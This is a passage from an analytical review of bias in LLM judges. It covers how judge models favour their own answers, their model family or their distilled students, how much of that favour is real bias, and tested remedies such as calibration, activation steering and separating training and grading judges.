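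Shared mistakes are also an unreliable sign of shared lineage. Kim and colleagues studied 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was 2.2 points higher when the models came from the same company, but about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models, company and architecture mattered more than accuracy. Strong models from different developers may make the same mistakes because some wrong answers are especially plausible, or because the models learned from much of the same public text.

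Newer judges also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, with a higher correlation among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. Replacing a related judge with a strong model from another company may therefore leave many of the same errors.

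### Judges and candidates from the same family

Family membership is easier to establish than similarity because developers name their models by family. Awuni and colleagues used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders. With 194 prompts, six pairs, two orders and four judges, this produced 9,312 judgments. If a judge chose different winners in the two orders, each answer received half a point.

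The simplest way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Awuni and colleagues instead compared the support each candidate family received from its own family's judge with the average support it received from the other three judges. They call this difference the family's lift. The table gives support in percent and differences in percentage points.

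| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Lift | Difference within the judge's row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Differences in answer quality explain much of why the Qwen judge looks strongly biased and the Yi judge looks neutral in the row comparison. The other judges rated Qwen's answers above average and Yi's well below. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers about half of the available points, while the other judges gave them only 42.1%, which suggests that the Yi judge favors them.

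In the notation of the formal definition, the row comparison measures 4/3 × (b + γ), where b is the family's strength and γ is the judge's special favor. The lift measures only 4/3 × γ. Strength added 8.4 points to Qwen's row figure and subtracted 8.0 from Yi's. Across the four families, strength had a correlation of 0.95 with the row figures and −0.24 with the lifts.

The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. All four families had a positive lift, although the lower end of Llama's interval, from 0.7 to 6.0, was close to zero. The average was nearly the same, at 6.6, when part of the experiment was rerun with the smaller judges and without the compression that the main run used to save memory.

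The factor of 4/3 makes a lift somewhat larger than the bonus a judge gives related models. The other three judges also favor their own families, which lowers the candidate's baseline. If every judge gave related models the same bonus, a lift of 6.7 points would correspond to a bonus of about 5 points.

Comparing judges controls for a candidate's strength only if all the judges respond to strength equally, and these judges didn't. When the order of the answers changed, Gemma's judge reversed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs and Qwen's in 42.1%. Each reversal counts as a tie, which raises a weak candidate's support toward 50% and lowers a strong candidate's. Gemma was a fairly weak candidate with the least consistent judge, and Qwen was the strongest candidate with the most consistent judge, so both would show some lift even without favoritism. If differences in support shrink in proportion to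 the share of reversed verdicts, this effect accounts for roughly two points of each family's lift and leaves most of it unexplained.

Reversals can also hide favoritism, because they are counted as ties even if the judge had a preference. In the pairs where judges chose the same winner both times, the average difference was 21.1 points. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a better estimate, because the more consistent judges contributed far more of those pairs.

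### The human check and the role of likelihood

Awuni and colleagues also compared the judges with three human annotators, who labeled 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 had usable verdicts from all four judges.

The researchers then estimated how much being from the judge's model family raised an answer's odds of support. The increase was 45% (coefficient 0.370) without adjusting for the human verdict and 47% (0.382) with the adjustment. If related judges were simply recognizing better answers, the adjustment should have reduced the effect.

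This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the design made the result almost inevitable. All four judges read every answer, and exactly one judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Sharing a family is therefore uncorrelated with any property of the answer, including its length, author and whether people liked it. In a linear regression, controlling for any of these properties would leave the shared-family coefficient unchanged. In the logistic model used here, it can shift the coefficient slightly, usually upward.

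The check therefore doesn't rule out that a related judge detects real merits that the other judges miss. Another test would be to compare the judges' choices with the human labels. If related judges differ from the labels more often than other judges do on the same pairs, and mostly in favor of the models they are related to, the extra support is probably an error.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether the family coefficient changed when they controlled for how probable each judge found an answer, measured on its first 400 characters. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for this likelihood reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but the coefficient remained significant (p = 0.006).

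This result is consistent with judges favoring text they find predictable, but it doesn't show that predictability causes 61% of the favoritism. A third factor, such as a shared style of explanation, could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. Coefficients in logistic models also change for technical reasons when researchers add variables. A better test would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

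Of this study's findings, the likelihood result bears most directly on preference leakage, because a student's answers should also be more predictable to its teacher. If predictability drives much of the family effect, a teacher acting as judge should also favor its students somewhat.

### Families that show little or no bias

Llama had the smallest lift on this panel, and by the reasoning about baselines, about two of its 3.4 points could come from the other judges favoring their own families. Spiliopoulou and colleagues compared nine models' scores for 5,364 answers with ratings by trained human annotators and found no family preference in Llama or Mistral judges. Llama 3 8B even underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges did overrate their relatives. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet higher than the human ratings would predict.

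Their method compares one judge's scores for different answers and uses human ratings to adjust for differences in quality. If those ratings are noisy, some of the real difference in quality remains and looks like favoritism, as in the row comparison above. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28. However, GPT and Claude judges still favored their relatives when the researchers replaced the human ratings with average scores from other families' judges. The preference also extended to weaker relatives such as Claude 2, so noise in the ratings is unlikely to explain all of it.

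The effects were small in absolute terms, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A shift of 0.02, about the size of the estimated self-preference, would be enough to reverse the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The rubric study by Pombal and colleagues also found differences between model families. Besides its programming tests, it used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with specific criteria that judges use to assess answers. There was no ground truth, so the researchers compared each judge with a majority vote of five large models, after adjusting for the judge's overall leniency. The Llama judges again showed no strong preference for their family. Gemma judges overrated Gemma models, especially the smallest, Gemma 3 4B.

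The two larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma 3 4B by 3.1 and 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, but most of the judges were too generous to this model, whatever their family. Both Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges overrated it by 3.2 to 4.9 points. The evidence for family preference is much stronger when Gemma 3 4B is the judge. It overrated the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models by 8.5 and 5.8 points, while no judge from another family overrated either by more than 0.7.

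A family label alone is a poor guide to a judge's behavior, because a small judge may well have biases that a large one in the same family doesn't. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that training judges to have different characters also changed their scores for identical stories. The judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

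In Li and colleagues' training experiments, Llama judges also favored their own students less than Gemini judges favored theirs. These studies used different versions of Llama and different tasks, so their agreement suggests the pattern isn't a coincidence, though its cause is unknown.

### Leaderboards and human votes

The audits above don't include any known teacher-student pairs. Li and colleagues looked for such pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Preview is the judge. They compared AlpacaEval's rankings with those of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote on models' answers. A model that GPT-4 Preview unfairly favored should rank higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena.

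GPT-4 Preview itself ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues count as students of OpenAI's models, ranked 1.33 places higher on average. The researchers conclude that preference leakage affects real leaderboards substantially, and more than self-preference does.

Four models are too few to support this. An average gain of 1.33 places across three models is only four places in total. If one model had gained one place fewer, the average would have been 1.00, the same as for GPT-4 Preview. The two figures are also not really comparable, because a model as strong as GPT-4 Preview has few places to gain. And the three Vicuna models are different sizes of one model, so they aren't three independent tests.

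The comparison also lacks a control group. AlpacaEval and LMArena use different questions and methods, so many models would change rank even with a fair judge. Attributing the Vicuna models' rise to their training would require knowing how far similar models without an OpenAI teacher moved. Li and colleagues explain that few teacher-student pairs are public and that re-evaluating every entry with other judges would cost too much. It would be cheaper to have several judges score the saved answers of a few dozen models, and researchers could then compare the judges as Awuni and colleagues did.

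Their family panel gives a better idea of how much a judge's favor could affect a leaderboard. The average lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighboring models in AlpacaEval's top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points in May 2026. These gaps are small enough that a much smaller bias could change the order, but the lift and the gaps measure different things, so the comparison doesn't mean that the current order is wrong.

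### Hidden links between families

All of these audits treat models from different developers as unrelated unless there is public evidence of a link. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that most models are probably related to some degree, through distillation or similar training data, and that how to measure this is an open question. For example, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. They know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

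In a family audit, hidden links would usually make the bias look smaller than it is. Suppose Yi had learned from Qwen's outputs. Qwen's judge might then favor Yi's answers, which would raise the baseline for Yi and reduce Yi's measured lift. Such links could also help explain why some families appear to have no bias.

Hidden training links could explain part of the effect in the study by Goel and colleagues. A judge may favor a similar model from another company because one was trained on the other's outputs, both were trained on a third model's outputs, or both developed the same mistakes independently. The correlation between similarity and preference would look the same in all three cases, but only the first two involve a training link.

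## How much of the measured favor is bias

A judge may score a related model's answers highly because they are better than the alternatives. It may also choose a bad answer because the question is too hard for it, in which case it might have chosen any model's bad answer. Both can raise the measured bias without any favoritism. Researchers have examined these explanations most closely for self-preference, using questions whose answers a computer can check.

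### Preferring a right answer and preferring a wrong one

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. The questions covered mathematics (MATH500), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (MBPP+). They focused on pairs with exactly one correct answer, calling self-preference legitimate if the judge chooses its own correct answer and harmful if it chooses its own wrong one.

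Strong models were usually right when they preferred their own answers. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer in one of these mathematics pairs. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90 on the three benchmarks.

But when Qwen2.5-72B had the wrong answer and the other model had the right one, it chose its own 86.2% of the time. The two figures are compatible because the model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs, and it chooses that answer in 93 of those pairs and in 4 of the other 5. It then chooses its own answer 97 times, and 93 of those choices, or 96%, are correct.

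The 86.2% figure is an average over seven opponents, each counted equally. Qwen chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The five weaker opponents rarely solved a problem that Qwen got wrong, so those 100% rates are probably based on only a few cases. On mathematics, harmful self-preference rose from 57.5% to 86.2% between the smallest and largest Qwen judges, but only from 32.7% to 34.3% between the smallest Llama judge and Llama-3.3-70B.

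These figures don't show why a judge accepts its own mistakes. It may make the same mistake again when grading, in which case it would accept that mistake in any answer, regardless of who wrote it, as in the answer-key test by Kim and colleagues.

### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two kinds of error that a judge can make about its own answers. Let A be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is really better. Let I be the rate at which it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and L the rate when it is better. The judge votes for itself in A·L + (1 − A)·I of all comparisons and deserves to win A of them, so

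Bias = (1 − A)·I − A·(1 − L).

The first term is unearned credit, and the second is merit the judge fails to recognize. If A is 0.6, I is 0.4 and L is 0.8, unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and unrecognized merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The bias is the difference between them, only 0.04, although the judge gets 28% of the comparisons wrong.

The bias also depends on how good the judge's own answers are. With the same I and L, it is 0.16 if the judge's answers deserve to win 40% of comparisons and −0.08 if they deserve to win 80%. A judge that chose at random would have a bias of 0.2 if its answers deserved to win 30%. So a positive bias of this kind is not enough to show that a judge's choices depend on who wrote the answers.

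### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues' solution is to measure how the same judge treats another model's equally unsuccessful answer. Their test has four steps:

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer, averaged over both orders.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a stand-in, another model that also lost to the reference on that question, and measure the probability again. If there are several stand-ins, average them.
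4. Subtract the second probability from the first, and test whether the average difference over all such questions is above zero.

A judge that errs only because the questions are hard should choose both losing answers equally often. Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to four earlier studies of self-preference, and their main results table lists 54 combinations of judge and dataset.

The corrected results vary widely. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time and for the stand-ins' wrong answers 41.1% of the time. The corrected figure is the difference between these rates, −7.6 percentage points. On AlpacaEval, Gemma-2-9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time and for the stand-ins' 20.6% of the time, so a preference of 22.9 points remained.

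The table shows how judge size matters for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval. It gives the average probability, in percent, that a judge votes for an inferior answer over a better one by Llama-3.1-70B.

| Judge's parameters | Its own inferior answer | A stand-in's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
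| 7 billion | 35.8 | 32.5 | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 10.4 | 11.9 |

Larger judges were better at rejecting inferior answers, but they improved much more on other models' answers than on their own. The smallest judge was close to guessing. This changes the meaning of the finding in *Beyond the Surface* that larger Qwen judges showed less self-preference against the same opponent. A judge that guesses picks its own answers about half the time, however few wins they deserve. Most of the smallest judge's 41.7 points was therefore probably noise, and favoritism in the stricter sense grew with size.

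Llama judges showed little favoritism in several of the audits, but Llama-3.3-70B had the largest difference in Roytburg and colleagues' main table, 23.3 points on MMLU.

### What the 89.6% figure measures

The best-known number from this study is 89.6%, which the paper describes in two nearly opposite ways. The abstract reads as if the results that remained significant account for 89.6% of all self-preference. The introduction attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty.

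The results table supports the introduction. It gives the percentage by which the correction reduced the original figure for each combination, such as 47.4% for Gemma on AlpacaEval. The reduction averages 89.6% over the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries and 93.5% over all 54.

The original figure counts every vote for the judge's own inferior answer, including the mistakes that any fallible judge would make, so the average reduction doesn't mean that nine tenths of the favoritism found in earlier studies was imaginary. A judge that guesses starts at 50% and shows a reduction of 100%, so the average partly reflects how many weak judges the study included. Reductions above 100%, such as Llama's on QuALITY, also offset cases in the average where a preference remained. In the 28 combinations with a statistically significant preference after the correction, the average reduction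 was 75%.

### How well the stand-ins match

The test depends on the two losing answers being equally bad. That holds on multiple-choice questions, where both are wrong, but may not on AlpacaEval, where an answer can lose narrowly or badly. Three other models decided which AlpacaEval answers lost. In *Beyond the Surface*, which supplied these labels, the models' choices matched human choices on 74% of 100 samples. If Gemma's answers lost more narrowly than the stand-ins' did, rating them higher would be right, and some of the remaining 22.9 points would not be bias.

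In one collection of news articles, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries in 49.2% of cases and for the stand-ins' inferior summaries in 67.0%, which seems to reverse the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues had found. But the stand-ins included newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. GPT-4 may have chosen the stand-ins' supposedly worse summaries so often because its standards differ from GPT-5's, or because the stand-ins wrote better summaries than GPT-4 did. There were also only 59 examples.

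On the three benchmarks with checkable answers, Roytburg and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison, using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge. A judge that favors its own answer only because of the conclusion should have no preference between the two. Eight of the eleven judges showed no preference for their own answer, but Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. These three must have responded to something else in the text, such as the reasoning, the style or its familiarity. This is the study's best evidence that strong judges favor their own writing for reasons other than shared mistakes.

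Stand-ins can also make the correction too large. If a judge favors any text that resembles its own, it will favor a similar stand-in too, and the subtraction will remove that part of the bias. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by excluding stand-ins that came from the judge's own family, which barely changed the results. But hidden training links between families could still make the correction too large.

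### What carries over to students

The preference leakage score compares two judges on the same answers, which controls for the quality of the answers but not for differences in the judges' ability or standards. A judge that guesses more often than the other can therefore seem to favor its own student. Suppose GPT-4o's student deserves to win 40% of its comparisons with Gemini's student. If Gemini judges perfectly, it picks GPT-4o's student 40% of the time. If GPT-4o guesses at random in half of the comparisons, it picks its own student 45% of the time and appears to favor it by five points. If the student deserved to win 60%, GPT-4o would pick it 55% of the time and appear to be biased against it.

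Guessing only moves a win rate toward 50%, so it can't explain the strongest result in the training experiments. When Gemini compared its own student with LLaMA's, its verdicts were further from an even split than the human verdicts. Gemini's preference for its own student's answers must therefore have a systematic cause, although that cause could be a different standard of quality or mistakes the student had learned from Gemini.

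Roytburg and colleagues found that strong judges reject other models' bad answers more reliably than their own. A student's answer falls between these two cases, since the judge didn't write it but the student was trained on the judge's outputs. If strong judges are lenient because a text is familiar, they should be somewhat lenient toward their students too, but students should gain little if the leniency depends on the judge having written the text itself.

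### A test with equally wrong students

Researchers could measure how much of the favor is bias by adapting the stand-in test to students. They would train two copies of one base model, student 1 on answers from the judge and student 2 on answers from an unrelated teacher. They would then select questions that both students got wrong and a third, unrelated model got right. For each question, the judge would compare each student's wrong answer with the third model's correct answer.

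One student's mistakes might simply be more convincing, so an unrelated judge should make the same comparisons. Write s_J(1) for the rate at which judge J votes for student 1's wrong answer, and use U for the unrelated judge. The favor shown to student 1 is then

[s_J(1) − s_J(2)] − [s_U(1) − s_U(2)].

For example, the related judge might vote for student 1's wrong answers 40% of the time and student 2's 25% of the time, while the unrelated judge's rates are 32% and 27%. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the favor is 10 points. Repeating the calculation on only the questions where both students gave the same wrong answer would help separate inherited beliefs from inherited style. If the 10 points disappeared, the judge was probably accepting mistakes it shared with its student, whereas if they remained, the student's writing style would be the more likely cause.

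Programming would be a good subject for this test, because it had the highest preference leakage score of any question type and researchers can run the programs to see which ones work. Mathematics answers are just as easy to check, but mathematics had the lowest score, so researchers could conclude little about other subjects from finding no effect there.

No study appears to have run this test. The closest for students is a smaller check by Li and colleagues, who collected human-judged comparisons in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student when people had preferred the other model, minus how often it chose the other model when people had preferred the student. In Roytburg and colleagues' notation, this is I − (1 − L), applied to the student's answers. The difference was 17.8 points, so GPT-4's mistakes favored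 its students.

This figure lacks the control that the stand-ins provide. GPT-4 might have overrated equally poor answers from models it had not taught just as much. Mistakes in the human labels can also distort the figure. Suppose the student is really better in 80 of 100 pairs and the human labels are wrong in a fifth of all pairs. A perfect judge would disagree with half of the labels that favor the other model but only 6% of those that favor the student, for an apparent bias of 44 points. If the student were really worse in 80 of the pairs, the same error rate would produce an apparent bias of −44 points. It's hard to tell whether 17.8 is too high or too low without knowing how often GPT-4's students really gave the better answer.

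*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer on checkable questions but groups models by family instead of by teacher. In the study, 21 models judged whether solutions to problems from nine benchmarks were correct. Judges that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their families, but slightly fewer from other families. This resembles the pattern in the Qwen results above. However, Lu and colleagues did not match the wrong solutions by question. A strong model tends to fail only on hard problems, where any judge would find its mistakes difficult to spot, so question difficulty may explain part of the increase.

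One of their model families, labeled DeepSeek-R1, may be relevant to students. Its models have at most 72 billion parameters, far fewer than R1 itself, so they are presumably the small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. If so, they are students of one teacher judging one another. The larger ones often accepted more of the others' wrong solutions. R1 was not among the judges, so the results don't show whether the teacher would have been equally lenient.

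## Tests of ways to reduce the tilt

An evaluator who suspects preference leakage can correct the judge's verdicts, change the judge or bring in other judges. Researchers have tested remedies of each kind, but mostly on related problems such as self-preference and shared mistakes. Many also require information about the models' lineage that an evaluator may not have.

### Correcting one judge's verdicts

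Li and colleagues tested five corrections on the human-judged pairs that produced the 17.8-point figure in the previous section. That figure is what they call Error Bias, the rate at which the judge wrongly chooses the student minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects the student.

Suppose people preferred the student in 40 of 100 pairs and the other model in 60. The judge wrongly chooses the student in 18 of the 60 pairs (30%) and wrongly rejects it in 6 of the 40 (15%), so Error Bias is 30 − 15 = 15 points.

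A correction can lower Error Bias without improving the judge. If it makes the judge wrongly reject the student in 12 of the 40 pairs and changes nothing else, Error Bias falls to zero, but the judge makes 30 mistakes instead of 24. Li and colleagues compare the corrections by Error Bias alone, so their results don't show what happened to accuracy.

| Correction | What the evaluator does | Must know which answer is the student's? | Error Bias |
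|---|---|---|---|
| None | Uses the judge as it is | No | 17.8 |
| Warning prompt | Tells the judge to avoid self-preference | No | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Has the judge reason before deciding | No | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites the prompts or answers first | No | 18.7 |
| Global calibration | Shifts every verdict by the same amount | Yes | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | Shifts each verdict by an amount estimated from similar cases | Yes | 7.3 |

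Only contextual calibration made a large difference. It is unsurprising that the warning failed, since judges in the recognition test could not reliably identify their students' answers. The results have no margins of error, so the small changes from the first three corrections may be noise.

Calibration works on the judge's probabilities. If the judge gives probability p to choosing the student's answer, one simple form of calibration replaces the log-odds log[p/(1 − p)] with

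log[p/(1 − p)] − b,

where b is the estimated favor toward the student. Global calibration uses one b for everything, while contextual calibration estimates b from held-out cases that resemble the new one. Suppose the judge prefers the student's answer with a probability of 60%. If b is 0.5 for writing questions, the corrected probability is 48% and the verdict flips. If b is only 0.1 for mathematics, the corrected probability is 58% and the verdict stands. A single value of 0.3 would correct too little in writing and too much in mathematics.

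The evaluator can't estimate b from the judge's probabilities alone, because students may give better answers on some subjects and deserve the preference. The evaluator also needs cases in which people have chosen the better answer. These cases must resemble the new one, because the training experiments showed that the tilt varies widely by subject.

This may also explain why global calibration made things worse. Li and colleagues say this method estimates the bias from the judge's probabilities of choosing each side. If it simply evened out those probabilities, it would push the judge toward students whose answers were usually worse.

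The paper's main text and appendix describe the test pairs differently, which affects what the benchmark measures. According to the main text, one answer in each pair came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to the appendix, the other answer came from GPT-4 itself. If so, the 17.8 points could be GPT-4's preference for its own answers over its students', which is the opposite of preference leakage. The appendix also describes calibration as comparing the judge's probabilities of choosing the "target" and the student, which fits this version. The results are therefore better evidence about correcting a judge that is related to an answer than about leakage in particular.

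Paraphrasing failed, although removing style from students' answers had cut the PLS for GPT-4o and Gemini by about half. One reason could be that ordinary paraphrasing mainly changes wording, which had the smallest effect in that experiment. The two results also rely on different measures. The PLS falls whenever two judges agree more, and having one model rewrite both students' answers could increase agreement without bringing either judge closer to human judgments. Error Bias compares the judge with people who read the original answers. Some of the 17.8 points may also come from mistakes in the human labels, which rewriting the answers can't remove. Calibration can cancel the effect of those mistakes along with real favoritism, so its success doesn't show that the judge became fairer.

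More general corrections can make a judge more accurate. *Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies on five judges, and one of them raised agreement with the reference verdicts by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were smaller and not statistically significant. The main results concern biases of style, length and order, so they don't show whether the strategies reduce favoritism toward related models.

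### Changing the judge's activations

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to one layer's activations to change the model's behavior without retraining it. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used this method against self-preference. Their judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. They counted a preference for its own summary as justified if at least two of three models from other families agreed.

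The researchers built vectors in two ways. In the first, they subtracted the average activations for biased verdicts from the average for unbiased ones. In the second, they searched for a vector that made the right verdict more likely and the biased verdict less likely. They used both methods with the summaries' authors hidden from the judge and with the authors shown. For comparison, they trained the judge with DPO. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that each method reversed.

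| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97 | 93 | 20 |
| Optimized vector, authors hidden | 97 | 47 | 50 |
| Optimized vector, authors shown | 23 | 78 | 83 |
| DPO | 49 | 11 | 8 |

An ideal correction would reverse every verdict in the first column and none in the other two. Three of the vectors corrected 97% of the unjustified votes, but the averaged vectors reversed nearly as many justified ones. The averaged vectors seem to have made the judge vote against its own summaries almost regardless of quality.

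The side effects are large enough to change which method looks best. Suppose the judge votes for itself 100 times and 60 of those votes are justified. The averaged vector with hidden authors would correct 39 mistakes but create 52 new ones, so the number of correct verdicts would fall from 60 to 47. The optimized vector with hidden authors would raise it to 71, and DPO to 73. DPO also preserved far more of the justified votes for GPT-3.5, so it was arguably the better remedy even though its headline figure was less impressive.

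Steering requires access to the judge's weights, which most users of commercial models don't have. It also requires examples of the bias, though not the judge's training history. Barzdukas and colleagues had such examples because they knew which summaries the judge had written. To correct preference leakage, a developer would need examples of the judge overrating its students, and so would have to know at least some of those students. No one has tested whether a vector learned from a judge's own text would also work on its students' text.

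### Cleaning a judge's training data

Liu and colleagues, who found that a small judge can learn to prefer its teacher's answers, tried to remove this bias from the training data with the help of a second model, the assistant. Their method has three stages:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs of answers as the teacher. The researchers use the pairs on which both agree to train a separate model with DPO. They use this model to estimate how far apart the two answers in each training example are in quality, and discard examples with too small a gap.
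2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers, then rewrites the teacher's feedback to take them into account.
3. The small judge trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten feedback.

The method more than doubled the judge's accuracy on the earlier test with GPT-4's deliberately bad answers, from 18.2% to 39.1% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the assistant and to 37.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. The judge's agreement with human votes from Chatbot Arena also rose slightly, from 58.3% to 59.8% and 60.8%, respectively.

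Both stages of data cleaning helped. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, filtering labels alone gave 27.4% on the bias test and rewriting feedback alone gave 33.5%. The result also depended heavily on how strictly the researchers filtered. Of the three thresholds they tried for the quality gap, the middle one gave 39.1% and the others gave 27.7% and 23.9%. Choosing the best threshold on the same test makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new data.

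Simply replacing the teacher worked almost as well on this test. A judge trained only on Qwen's evaluations scored 36.0%, 1.3 points below the full method with Qwen as assistant. Combining the two models mainly helped by raising agreement with people on ordinary answers from 56.5% to 60.8%.

The method requires the developer to know which model is the teacher and to find an assistant that doesn't share its bias. Yet GPT-3.5, a relative of GPT-4, worked slightly better as the assistant than the unrelated Qwen. The method may therefore work more by directing the judge's attention to serious flaws, which the deliberately bad answers contained, than by avoiding models related to the teacher. Testing the judge on ordinary answers from GPT-4 and its students would help distinguish these explanations. GPT-4 was the only teacher tested.

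### Using different judges for training and grading

Developers can also avoid the most direct form of leakage by using one model to train a system and another to grade it. Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, using about 33,000 children's stories written by Gemma 2. Each story had a cultural setting, and the task was to rank the stories by how well they reflected that culture. Llama-3.1-8B supplied the scores for training. Yi-1.5-9B supplied the scores for the final evaluation and was not used in training or in choosing model settings.

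The researchers evaluated the rankings with NDCG@5, a version of the search measure described earlier that covers the top five results. Under Yi's scores, a random order got 0.571 and sorting the stories by Llama's scores got 0.689, so the two judges' scores partly agree. But a ranker trained directly on Llama's scores got only 0.577, barely better than random. Nahhas and colleagues suggest that it had learned quirks of Llama's scoring that were absent from Yi's.

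The best ranker's score, 0.771, is harder to interpret because the paper describes that ranker in two conflicting ways. One description says it was trained on the output of the Llama-trained ranker, and the other says it was an existing model used without any training on the stories. Its score could show that Llama's preferences had carried over to a model that Yi rated highly only if the first description is correct.

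The study also doesn't measure how much leakage the separation removed, because all its reported evaluations use Yi's scores. Having Llama grade the same rankers would allow an estimate. If switching the judge from Yi to Llama raised the Llama-trained ranker's score much more than it raised the scores of unrelated rankers, the difference would be an estimate of the leakage that separation prevents.

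Nahhas and colleagues acknowledge that their design separates the judges' roles but not their pretraining. Llama and Yi probably learned from some of the same web text, so they may share social assumptions. The researchers argue that this overlap can't produce agreement by itself, because the two judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.05 on another story collection. The correlation was 0.65 on *Moral Stories*, which people wrote. But low agreement on one collection doesn't rule out a shared prejudice on another, and agreement between two models doesn't show whether their scores match human ratings.

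Separation requires the evaluator to know that the grader is unrelated to the training judge, which different family names don't guarantee.

### Having a second model check the first

A second judge can also review the first judge's reasoning before giving a final verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions with misleading cues, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain answer. Qwen2.5-72B answered first, then a model from another family read its reasoning and gave the final answer. The second model received no warning about bias. The table gives accuracy in percent for each kind of cue.

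| Judge | Majority opinion | Expert opinion | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen, checked by GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen, checked by GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen, checked by Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 alone | 87.5 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |

A model that resists a bias well on its own may be a poor checker. Kimi was right 87.5% of the time when it faced the majority cue by itself, but only 40.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning. No single checker was best for every cue, so Wang and colleagues chose one for each cue using a separate set of examples. This raised average accuracy on the remaining examples to 88.4%, compared with 80.5% for Qwen alone. Kimi alone averaged 88.6% on the full set, so replacing Qwen with Kimi might have worked as well where that was possible.

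These results don't support choosing the checker that differs most from the judge. Wang and colleagues measured how similarly the models behaved on a small set of probe questions. Kimi was the least like the others, while Qwen and the GPT models were about as similar to each other as models from the same family. Yet GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four cues, and Kimi was the worst for two.

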